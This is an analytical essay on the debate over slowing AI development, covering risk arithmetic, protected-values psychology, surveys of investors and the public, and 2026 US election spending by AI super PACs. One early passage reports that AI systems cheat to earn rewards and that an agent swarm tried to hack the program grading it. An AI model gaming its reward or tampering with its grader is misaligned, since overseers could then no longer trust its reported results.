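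The essay also argues against near-certain doom, but a far smaller risk is enough to justify a delay. Barnett and colleagues themselves call it concerning that AI systems cheat to earn rewards, and they count this among the most plausible future dangers. The swarm of agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026 showed the same fault on a larger scale when it tried to hack the program that graded it.

A better answer is that delay also brings catastrophic risks, and Bostrom lists many. Research could move to the military or to less careful countries. Chips could pile up during the pause and cause a dangerous jump in progress afterward. Enforcement could produce the tyranny that Verdon fears. The formula uses the net cut in risk, so it should include these risks. If a year's delay lowered the risk from AI by 2 percentage points but raised the risk of war or tyranny by 1.5, the net cut would be 0.5 points,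 too little to offset 60 million deaths.

An accelerationist can use this answer without dismissing risk, and it may sometimes succeed, but it works better against some delays than others. A company with a six-month lead over its rivals can spend two of those months on tests without a world government, and the pause ends by itself if the rivals catch up. Bostrom considers this the most attractive kind of pause for that reason.

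The remaining answer is that slowing down wouldn't make AI safer. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer by selling them, watching what went wrong and fixing it. Barnett and colleagues say OpenAI did the same with its language models, which became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any grand solution. They expect a long middle stage in which an AI, like Microsoft today, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. That would give people time to notice problems and correct them.

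However, if AI becomes safe through learning from experience, the length of the middle stage matters a great deal. Suppose engineers need four months to find and fix a serious fault. They can do this six times if the stage lasts two years, but only once if AI systems speed up their own development and the stage lasts four months. Learning from experience is a strong reason to release models, but it is also a reason to learn from each model before building the next.

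In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on the size of the advance. In Gan's analysis, slowing down by itself prolongs the first danger without reducing the second, so delay helps only if researchers use the time to learn how to make models safer. Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

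In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that develops AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it does a burst of safety research first and reaches each stage of development at most a year late, the chance falls to 8%. This reduction of 67 percentage points is about ninety times what is needed to justify a one-year delay under the break-even formula. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present it as a measurement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same figure as the upper end of a range and also tries 25%.

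The delay would be worth it even if the scenario exaggerated the benefit eightyfold. But if safety research were useless, the benefit would be zero and the accelerationists would be right about that delay. The two sides should therefore argue mainly about how productive safety research is. An accelerationist who did so would have to judge each delay separately and could no longer say that any deceleration is murder.

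### Why the word "murder" resists arithmetic

Accelerationists have respectable answers to the risk argument, so they can oppose most delays, though not all, without dismissing risk. Research on moral thinking suggests why someone might still oppose every delay.

In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people refuse to trade against anything else, such as never destroying a species. They argued that such values come from rules about what a person may do, not from judgments about results. They found that people who refuse the trade also tend to think the amount of harm doesn't matter, so breaking the rule once is as bad as breaking it many times. These people often get angry when someone proposes the trade and tend to deny that anyone has to make it.

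Most people treat the rule against murder this way. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to get organs for five dying ones. If slowing AI is murder, a regulator can't justify a delay by showing that it saves more people than it kills, so the break-even formula is no use to her. She also has no need to measure the delay, since a one-day delay is as forbidden as a ten-year one. Andreessen's confidence that technology can solve every material problem it creates looks a little like the denial that Baron and Spranca described, because it implies that nobody ever has to choose between speed and safety.

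Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested how people react when someone makes such a choice. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could either save a dying boy or save the hospital a million dollars. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose the boy. When he instead had to choose between two dying boys, people respected him more for thinking it over. Tetlock called the first choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one.

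A regulator who weighs the people who would die waiting for a drug against the people the drug might poison faces a tragic choice, and most of the public would probably want her to take her time. Andreessen describes her as letting people die out of fear, which makes even her deliberation look shameful. Some of Bostrom's critics similarly treated it as shameful to ask what chance of extinction a longer life is worth, although they also gave reasons. Protected values can therefore support caution as easily as speed, because a person who thinks nobody may gamble with the whole human race will reject the break-even formula as firmly as someone who thinks delay is murder.

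Ordinary approval of technology is a much looser commitment than a duty to accelerate. In *Moral Conviction*, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2005) measured whether people saw an opinion as part of their core sense of right and wrong, separately from how strong or important the opinion was. People with a moral conviction kept more distance from those who disagreed with them, and groups discussing a moralized issue found it harder to agree on a fair way to settle it. A woman who tells YouGov that technology has improved her life probably isn't expressing a moral conviction. Her approval involves no rule against safety tests, so she can ask for one and still like the technology. This fits the forced-choice polls, in which most voters put safety ahead of speed.

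All of this is an inference from how accelerationists write, because none of these researchers studied them. It may also overstate how rigid they are. "Murder" could be a slogan, and Andreessen has called many technologies double-edged swords, which suggests he is willing to weigh good against harm. Even people who sincerely claim a protected value often give it up when pressed. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that many people would allow exceptions once they had thought of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely.

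Researchers could ask accelerationists whether they would accept a one-day delay if it removed a 10% chance of extinction. The delay would lead to at most about 170,000 deaths and save 800 million lives on average. Someone who really thinks of delay as murder should refuse, or insist that no such case could arise. Accepting the delay means agreeing to weigh the deaths it causes against the risk it removes, and accelerationists who do so would then have to say how small a reduction in risk would no longer justify waiting a day.

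## Do money, position or values explain why investors reject caution?

An accelerationist who calls delay murder may be following a strict moral rule, but self-interest could also explain this. Andreessen and Horowitz earn more if AI companies grow quickly, and a rule that holds up a product costs their firm money. On this account, the doctrine gives investors a dignified way to argue for what they would want anyway, while the public is cautious because most people own little of those companies, expect to bear some of the harm while others profit, and doubt the people in charge.

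Suppose faster AI raises the price of AI shares by a fifth and costs one office worker in ten a year's pay. An investor with $50 million in AI shares gains $10 million. An office worker who earns $60,000 and holds $10,000 of the same shares in her pension gains $2,000 on the shares but loses an average of $6,000 in pay. Both could agree that AI makes the country richer and still disagree about how fast it should arrive.

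Andreessen can't easily object to explanations based on self-interest, because he uses one against large AI companies that support regulation. The doctrine could be both self-serving and correct. But self-interest would explain why investors reject caution if people with a stake in AI were both more optimistic about it and less willing to accept rules. Surveys show a large difference in optimism and a much smaller one in attitudes to rules.

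### Executives, investors and the public

Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what Americans want from companies, regularly asks whether AI will be a net positive for society within five years. The 2025 figures come from its *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025).

| Expect a net positive | Fall 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
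| Corporate leaders | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Investors | 80% | 94% | 76% |
| Public | 58% | 66% | 70% |

The first round ran from September 27 to November 14, 2025, and covered 2,052 adults, 98 investors and 111 executives at organizations with at least 500 employees. The investors had registered for a conference run by the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York charity that fights poverty, and only 56 of them were institutional investors. The group may care more about social problems than most people who manage money.

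The public's optimism probably grew less than the table suggests. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) warns that the second round left out people who neither used AI nor cared about it. That group was about 20% of adults in April. If all of them were pessimists, 56% of the whole public was optimistic (0.8 × 70%), slightly fewer than in the fall.

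A financial stake evidently doesn't keep an investor's opinion of AI from changing. The optimistic share of investors fell by 18 points between January and April, and the same company recruited them both times. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) points to rising costs and to several alarming events, including Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

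Most of these optimists also accept caution. In April, 62% of investors were highly concerned about safety and security, and 20% about the United States falling behind in AI. All three groups still ranked safety above competitiveness in July, according to Just Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern*. In January, 79% of investors and 78% of corporate leaders thought AI needed more oversight than social media had received, compared with 59% of the public. Governments left social media largely alone, so this is a modest demand, but Andreessen would oppose it.

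Self-interest is easier to see in questions about who should pay. In the first round, executives and investors supported rules against misinformation but were less keen than the public on taxing AI use and AI profits. In April, 58% of the public wanted companies to spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on workers who lose their jobs to AI, but only 17% of corporate leaders agreed. Most leaders also thought 5% or less was enough for safety, while 59% of the public and 56% of investors wanted more. Safety spending comes out of owners' profits, so simple self-interest doesn't explain why investors sided with the public. They may think safety protects their returns.

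The public and investors also have similar expectations about who will lose. In April, 72% of the public said AI benefits shareholders and 32% said it benefits workers. Among investors, 82% expected AI to worsen unemployment and 78% expected it to worsen social division and inequality, yet three quarters still called it a net positive. The gap in optimism may therefore come partly from how heavily each group weighs the harms both expect, and harms are easier to discount when they will fall on someone else.

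### People who build AI

AI researchers have a different kind of stake, because their careers depend on the technology. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with 1,013 experts, surveyed between August and October that year. The experts were U.S.-based and had written papers or given talks for AI conferences.

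Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. They were also more hopeful for the country, with 56% expecting a positive effect over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But similar shares of both groups, 56% of experts and about six in ten adults, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

The experts' employers mattered more when Pew asked about trust. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Working for a company may make people think better of it. People who distrust companies may choose to work at universities, and company employees may know about safety work that outsiders can't see. Pew's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

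Optimism about AI is high even where few people can expect to get rich from an early release. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world in June and July 2024, 77% of whom worked at universities or research organizations. Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. However, the researchers' top three likely harms were the same as the public's: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

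O'Donovan and colleagues advise readers to be skeptical when people with a financial or political stake assess a technology. The advice is sensible, but in their survey and Pew's, people close to AI disagree with the public mostly about its benefits. Both surveys date from 2024, when AI systems were much weaker, so the experts' worries may have grown since.

### The price of taxis and flowers

A founder who opposes regulation may be protecting a company or may believe in free markets. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) tried to distinguish these motives in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They argued that founders' opposition comes partly from a predisposition, a general leaning such as trust in markets that shapes a person's views on many particular policies.

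In the last week of February 2017, researchers emailed founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of the 691 who replied (16%), 603 were American citizens or residents. Most were millionaires. The researchers also asked 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public the same questions.

The founders' views fit neither American party. In *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020), Malhotra summarized them as "Let the markets operate how they should and redistribute income after the fact." On redistribution, founders were as liberal as Democrats, with 82% supporting universal health care even if it raised taxes and 83% supporting higher taxes on people who earn over $1 million. On regulation, they were close to Republican donors. For example, 82% wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber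 as strictly as taxis. When the survey offered four combinations of policies, 60% of founders chose light regulation together with taxing the wealthy to pay for social programs. No other group in the main survey reached 37%.

To separate values from self-interest, the researchers randomly asked half their respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Founders who cared only about their own industry should have been more forgiving of Uber. Among the public, 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans thought Uber's pricing was fair, and majorities in both parties thought the florists' was unfair.

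The founders' view of prices evidently doesn't depend on who profits. But the experiment had little chance of detecting any extra sympathy for Uber, because nearly every founder approved of the florists too. The founders' answers may also reflect knowledge as much as values, since economists often defend surge pricing by arguing that higher fares bring more drivers onto the road.

Another experiment was more likely to reveal self-interest. Respondents rated the statement that government regulation of business does more harm than good, and the researchers randomly replaced "business" with a particular industry. On a four-point scale with a midpoint of 2.5, founders averaged 2.6 for business in general. Their agreement rose by about 0.3 points when the statement was about technology, which is consistent with self-interest. However, Democratic donors' agreement rose by about 0.5 points, so the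 founders showed no special favor to their own industry.

In the same experiment, founders didn't seem to oppose regulation in every industry. Their average fell to about 2.1 for finance and 2.2 for pharmaceuticals, so they leaned toward disagreeing that regulating drug companies does more harm than good. Andreessen's argument about unseen deaths relies heavily on drug regulation, and the typical founder in 2017 apparently didn't accept that argument.

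Broockman and colleagues also surveyed Stanford undergraduates in March 2018, before most of them could have had a company to protect. Among computer science students, 57% chose light regulation combined with taxing the wealthy, compared with 39% of biology students. Some of the computer science students may have been thinking about future stock options, but the result suggests that technology attracts people who already dislike regulation. On labor unions, however, the computer science students resembled other Democrats, while 74% of founders wanted unions to have less influence. Founders may have turned against unions only once they had employees.

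Broockman told Gelfand that he was sure self-interest explained some of the founders' views. The founders' support for taxes is weaker evidence against self-interest than it seems. Suppose a founder is certain to sell her company for $50 million. A five-point tax increase would cost her $2.5 million, but a rule that halved her chance of selling would cost her $25 million on average. She could therefore support the tax increase and still oppose the rule out of self-interest.

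The survey also predates the dispute over AI by years. Its questions covered drones, self-driving cars and internet data, but not tests for a system that might help someone build a weapon. A person can think florists should set their own prices and still want a company to test a dangerous product. The survey underrepresents founders whose companies had closed, so most respondents were people for whom markets had worked well. It covers founders and chief executives rather than investors, though many investors, including Andreessen, started out as founders.

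### What an investor's job teaches

An investor's position may encourage a preference for speed, even apart from greed or prior values. Suppose a venture capitalist puts $1 million into each of ten startups. Nine fail, but the tenth returns $30 million, tripling her total investment. Each failure costs her $1 million, while missing the successful company would have cost her $29 million in profit. After a few years of this, she will have learned, correctly, that excessive caution costs her more than backing bad companies.

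The lesson holds only because the investor can't lose more than she put in, and her failed startups don't harm her other investments. When Andreessen applies the same attitude to a technology that might cause irreversible damage, he may be using a rule that has served him well where nothing irreversible happens. Regulators learn the opposite rule because they get blamed for bad approvals.

This would explain why a sincere investor could underrate the risk of catastrophe, but it would also predict that most venture capitalists share Andreessen's outlook, and some clearly don't. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the group Reframe Venture surveyed 56 venture capitalists in North America, Europe and elsewhere about responsible AI. Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*, reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed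 financially, rising to 83% among those with more than five years' experience. More than 90% saw major investment opportunities in products that make AI trustworthy, such as systems for checking and governing it.

These investors are unlikely to be typical. Fehlinger works for an institute that helped run the survey, the survey's organizers promote responsible AI to investors, and 56 people is a small sample. The answers also don't amount to support for regulation, because an investor who believes that careful companies earn more could conclude that markets will reward care and no law is necessary. Even so, the survey shows that investors can have financial reasons to favor caution. The owner of a company that tests AI systems would profit from a law requiring tests, just as Andreessen would profit from its defeat.

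### How AI executives write about risk

The divisions among these elites also appear in their public writing. In March 2025, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* identified 19 people with great power over AI, mostly chief executives and chief technology officers of leading AI companies, along with managing partners of venture firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. The study found 32 long texts that members of this group had published since 2017, and selected two by each of the seven who had written most substantially on the subject: Sam Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

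The researcher labeled sentences that expressed or contradicted the belief that technology solves problems better than other methods do. Each label is worth one or two points, and the totals are divided by the text's length in thousands of words. For example, a 2,000-word text with six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress (two points each) and four that put efficiency first (one point each) has 16 points, or 8 per thousand words. The final score is this number minus the points per thousand words for contrary sentences.

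The scores varied widely, including among investors who had money in the leading laboratories by 2025. Andreessen's two texts were among the most one-sided in favor of the doctrine, and his manifesto was the only one of the 14 texts that acknowledged no concerns. A 2022 text co-written by Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, was almost evenly balanced. Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy leaned furthest against the doctrine.

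Five of the seven authors moved toward the doctrine. Khosla's 2017 text was close to neutral, and his 2024 text was strongly favorable. His firm invested in OpenAI in 2019, between the two texts, which fits self-interest as an explanation. But ChatGPT also came out in that period, and it could have made an honest observer more enthusiastic. Two texts per person are not enough to tell these causes apart.

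The study's author openly opposes the doctrine, devised the labels and applied them. Under the scoring rules, a text scores higher on the doctrine for rebutting a concern about AI, even if the rebuttal is right, or for proposing a technical remedy. Buterin would score higher for recommending air filters against an AI-designed virus. The scores therefore can't show that a text is excessively optimistic, though the study sometimes implies that they do. The comparison between authors is more reliable, because the same rules apply to Andreessen and Taneja.

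Under this framing, the study also counts 18 of the 19 as rejecting the concern for safety because they didn't sign the 2023 open letter asking for a pause. Yet leaders of three major laboratories soon signed the statement on extinction risk. People can worry about a danger and still think a six-month pause is a bad remedy.

### Optimists without a stake, cautious people with one

At least 29% of Americans both feel helped by technology and want more regulation of its makers. Most of them have no company profits to protect, so their views fit the explanation from self-interest. Their views fit the explanation from predispositions equally well if they lack the founders' trust in markets.

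Some of them do seem to trust markets, though. In Broockman and colleagues' survey, 62% of Republicans in the general public chose a combination of policies that included light regulation of business. In the 2026 Rutgers poll, 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. The surveys were nine years apart and asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a general liking for free markets doesn't lead most people to oppose AI rules. Founders may apply free-market principles more consistently because regulation is part of their daily work or costs them more.

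Expecting to benefit from AI doesn't make people much less cautious either. In August 2026, Just Capital asked 1,000 adults online about pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Overall, 72% supported the idea, as did 78% of people who used AI every day. The question mentioned a benefit of slowing down but none of the costs. Annenberg's poll found frequent users less eager for regulation than nonusers, but only slightly.

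Self-interest doesn't easily explain why some people with a large stake in AI favor caution. Amodei has called for a slower pace while running a company that profits from AI, and the experts and investors in these surveys mostly want more oversight. Andreessen would answer that rules protect established companies from startups, so Amodei's caution is selfish too. That may be partly true, but if both support for rules and opposition to them count as selfish, self-interest explains neither unless it can predict who will take which side. If rules favor large laboratories, those laboratories should want them, yet OpenAI's president helped to launch a political network that opposes state AI laws.

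The explanation from values also risks being circular. Saying that Andreessen opposes rules because he values markets explains little if his opposition is the only evidence that he values them. Broockman and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions about florists to measure how much respondents valued markets. Nobody has yet done the same for the investors who now argue about AI.

### Evidence that would decide

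Researchers could rerun the florist experiment, asking about safety instead of prices. They would ask a random half of a large sample of venture capitalists whether the government should require independent tests before a company sells a powerful AI model, and ask the other half the same question about a new pesticide or heart implant. Investors who trust markets on principle should object to both requirements, while those protecting their portfolios should object mainly to the AI tests, especially if AI companies make up much of what they own. An investor who objects to neither, or only to the pesticide tests, would fit neither explanation.

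An investor might oppose tests for AI but accept them for implants because she honestly thinks regulators understand implants better. The survey could therefore also ask about policies that speed technology up at the investor's own expense. For instance, a government could pay universities to build free AI models that compete with the companies in her fund. She has a reason to welcome this if she believes that faster progress saves lives, but not if she mostly wants her companies to succeed. Accelerationists who dislike government spending might still refuse on principle, so the survey should also offer a policy that doesn't require it, such as shorter software patents.

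Tracking people's views as their financial stakes change would provide stronger evidence than any single survey. Researchers could question founders before and after they sell their companies, or follow fund managers as they buy and sell shares in AI laboratories. If opposition to rules falls after they sell, money was part of the cause, but if it stays the same for years, values or habits of thought are a better explanation.

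The same test would be easier to run as an experiment on the public. Researchers could give a random half of a survey panel $500 of shares in AI companies to hold for a year, then ask both halves about safety tests and the pace of AI. Finding no effect would be weak evidence about investors, because $500 is so much less than a $50 million stake. But if the shares made people noticeably less cautious, it would be hard to believe that much larger holdings have no influence on investors.

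## Can approval of technology be turned into votes against regulation?

In a legislature, investors' motives matter less than whether their side can win votes. In 2025 and 2026, the financial backers of accelerationist doctrine had a clear goal in American politics and more than $100 million to spend on it, and most of the public felt helped by technology. If explaining the connection can turn people who like technology against regulation, the backers had a good opportunity to do so.

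### One rulebook for fifty states

Andreessen's firm and its allies wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws with a single, light set of federal rules. Asking for uniform rules is separate from asking for light ones, since Congress could also preempt state laws with rules stricter than any state's.

The case for uniform rules is reasonable by itself. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association's president, Matt Schruers, complains that some laws require online services to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it. He thinks such conflicts hurt small companies most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that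 states had acted because Congress hadn't, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Fiefia objected to a proposal to override state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

Congress came closest to preemption in the summer of 2025, when the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but its rules keep out provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the Senate's commerce committee, therefore rewrote the ban to require states to pause their AI laws to stay eligible for additional federal broadband money. Inside Privacy reports that 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the plan. The Senate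 Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement by the Democrats who fought the plan, adds that the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed it.

Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed during a 27-hour session of voting, and on July 1 senators removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1. That count exaggerates the opposition, because only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own proposal once it was lost. Even so, the provision needed only a simple majority and did not win one in a Senate that Republicans controlled.

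President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The following March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that no president or agency can override a state law without Congress (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

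In July 2026 a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding certain obligations for developers of the largest models. On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan announced a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum, or "floor". For example, if the federal law gave companies fifteen days to report a dangerous incident and a new state rule gave them three, the July version would block the state rule but the rewrite would allow it. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, so a floor gives the industry much less than it wanted.

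### A campaign that seldom mentioned AI

Leading the Future, the network that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman helped launch, aims to elect members of Congress who would vote for a light national regulatory framework. Its strategists copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. They spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, which showed other politicians the risk of opposing it.

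Besides Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, the early donors included the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its main committee reported only about $50 million in its filings, so the larger figure probably includes pledges and money for affiliated groups. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) put the total at more than $140 million by April. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave all of the $25 million that the main committee raised in the first three months of 2026.

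The network spent this money through American Mission, its affiliate for Republicans, and Think Big, its affiliate for Democrats. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the strategists planned to talk about what mattered to voters, such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant leaving out AI altogether. In Texas, American Mission praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. Its first advertisement for him had no direct mention of AI, only a line about investing in American technology to beat China (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). In Illinois, the AI and crypto industries both paid for television advertisements and fliers that only occasionally alluded to their businesses, and Fortune (2026) judged that they "spent big and lost often".

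The rival network did much the same. Public First, which two former members of Congress founded to elect supporters of stricter AI rules, backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. One super PAC advertisement for her quoted Trump saying she "will never let you down" (Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*). Political consultants generally think that voters care more about prices and parties than about a donor's main issue, so leaving AI out of the advertisements doesn't prove that the donors were hiding an unpopular opinion.

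But it does limit what their victories can show. A Texan who voted for Gober because he promised lower prices hadn't heard the argument that slowing AI kills people, so he couldn't have accepted or rejected it. To test whether ordinary optimists will follow the doctrine, the network would have had to tell them what it is. Andreessen has said that the masses are already optimistic and that only elites stand in the way. If he is right, ads praising AI should have won votes easily, but strategists working with his money chose not to run them.

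### The race against Alex Bores

The network fought openly over regulation in one race, a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had led passage of New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to disclose safety information. In his campaign, he proposed independent tests for the most advanced models and plans for a possible off switch. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and on June 23 he lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

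Even here the network mostly argued about something other than regulation. Think Big attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company that does business with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores answered that he had left over that work, and noted that Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was one of the network's donors.

The effect of the industry's spending is hard to isolate. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. AI safety groups spent more than $19 million for Bores, over twice what the industry spent against him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that his chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may well have helped him by making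 him famous, but the $19 million in support would also have raised his chances, and at 31% he was still expected to lose.

Lasher's victory also wasn't a vote for lighter regulation. He supported a national moratorium on building data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, and he told both AI networks in his victory speech that he wouldn't take direction from them. Leading the Future had spent its largest sum of the year to that point helping to elect him.

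The network could still hope that the defeat would frighten other politicians, as Brown's had in 2024, but it caused problems among the network's own donors. Brockman and his wife had given half of the $50 million they promised when he told OpenAI's staff in late September that he had no plans to give the rest. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes his explanation that the committee had become "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from employees. In October Conway, the only named Democratic donor, also said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

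Brockman's retreat is better evidence of his colleagues' views than of his own, since he called the donation a distraction rather than a mistake. Many of those who build AI, and who presumably think it useful, did not want their company's president to pay for a campaign against regulating it. Some current and former OpenAI employees gave money to the other side. So did John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who supported Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives formed in June to oppose Leading the Future (Arizona Capitol Times (2026)).

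### Counting the winners

On November 3, 2026, voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future had backed, according to a Bloomberg count republished by NDTV Profit. Two races were still undecided. Of the 17 candidates Public First backed, 10 won. Comparing these success rates (85% and 59%) is misleading because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI.

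A total of 41 wins in 48 races can include a poor record in close ones. If 40 of the 48 candidates had run in safe seats and 39 of them had won, the network would have needed only two wins in the other eight races to reach 41. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a WIRED report that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost. They included Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on Graham, depending on the source. Fairshake also had an 85% success rate in 2024, but twelve of its wins came in close races.

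The strategists seem to have noticed the danger. According to an analysis of federal records in The Intercept, summarized by HR NEWS (2026), the two AI networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank in late October. It also had another reason to prefer primaries, where fewer people know the candidates and a donor's money does more to make them known.

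Public First spent more than $63 million by its own account, against at least $54 million for its rival, so the cautious side wasn't outspent. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million in February, and Scripps News reported in September that half of the $80 million raised had come from Anthropic. A spokesman told CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that the $20 million was for educating the public and couldn't pay for political campaigns, though a restricted gift may free other money for campaigns. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two of the most sweeping state AI laws. Rutinel made his AI record central to his campaign, so his victory is better evidence of voters' views than a win by a candidate who kept quiet about AI.

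Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed don't share its aims. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First had also run advertisements for Donalds, praising his apparent opposition to preemption, so both networks could count him as a success.

The network may still get some of what it wants. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, so a minority can block a strict federal law. But a federal law preempting state laws also needs 60 votes. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws stay in force, and Democrats, who now hold 30 governorships, can add to them.

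### A rejection of the doctrine or a bad year for Republicans

Opponents of the industry saw the election as a verdict on AI. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% called data centers "crucial" to their choice of a congressional candidate, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% would oppose a new one in their community. Local ballots included 41 measures to restrict data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, and all but one passed. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising a moratorium on data center construction. Brown, whom Fairshake had helped to defeat two years earlier, won a Senate seat in Ohio after attacking his opponent over tax breaks for data centers.

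*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also reports that Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, thinks the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where her party most needed it to. Her opinion carries some weight because it goes against her side's interest, and the race with China is one of the main public arguments for a light national framework.

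Others think the industry suffered only because it was associated with the Republicans. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, called the election "a referendum on Trump and his economy" and dismissed talk of an AI election as wishful thinking. Exit polls support this view. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats, as did those whose finances had worsened. Most voters also disapproved of Trump's tariffs and of military action against Iran. A swing on that scale would have defeated many Republicans who had never taken a position on AI.

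The results for Republicans on the cautious side are more telling. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, promised to stop issuing permits for data centers before the election and still lost to Hinojosa. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, while the Democrats it supported did better (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). If voters had mainly been punishing opposition to regulation, these Republicans' positions should have given them some protection. Perhaps they did, but not enough to win.

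Party loyalty was stronger than dislike of data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted Republican. This is consistent with Converse's argument that many people's opinions on particular issues are only loosely connected to their choice of party.

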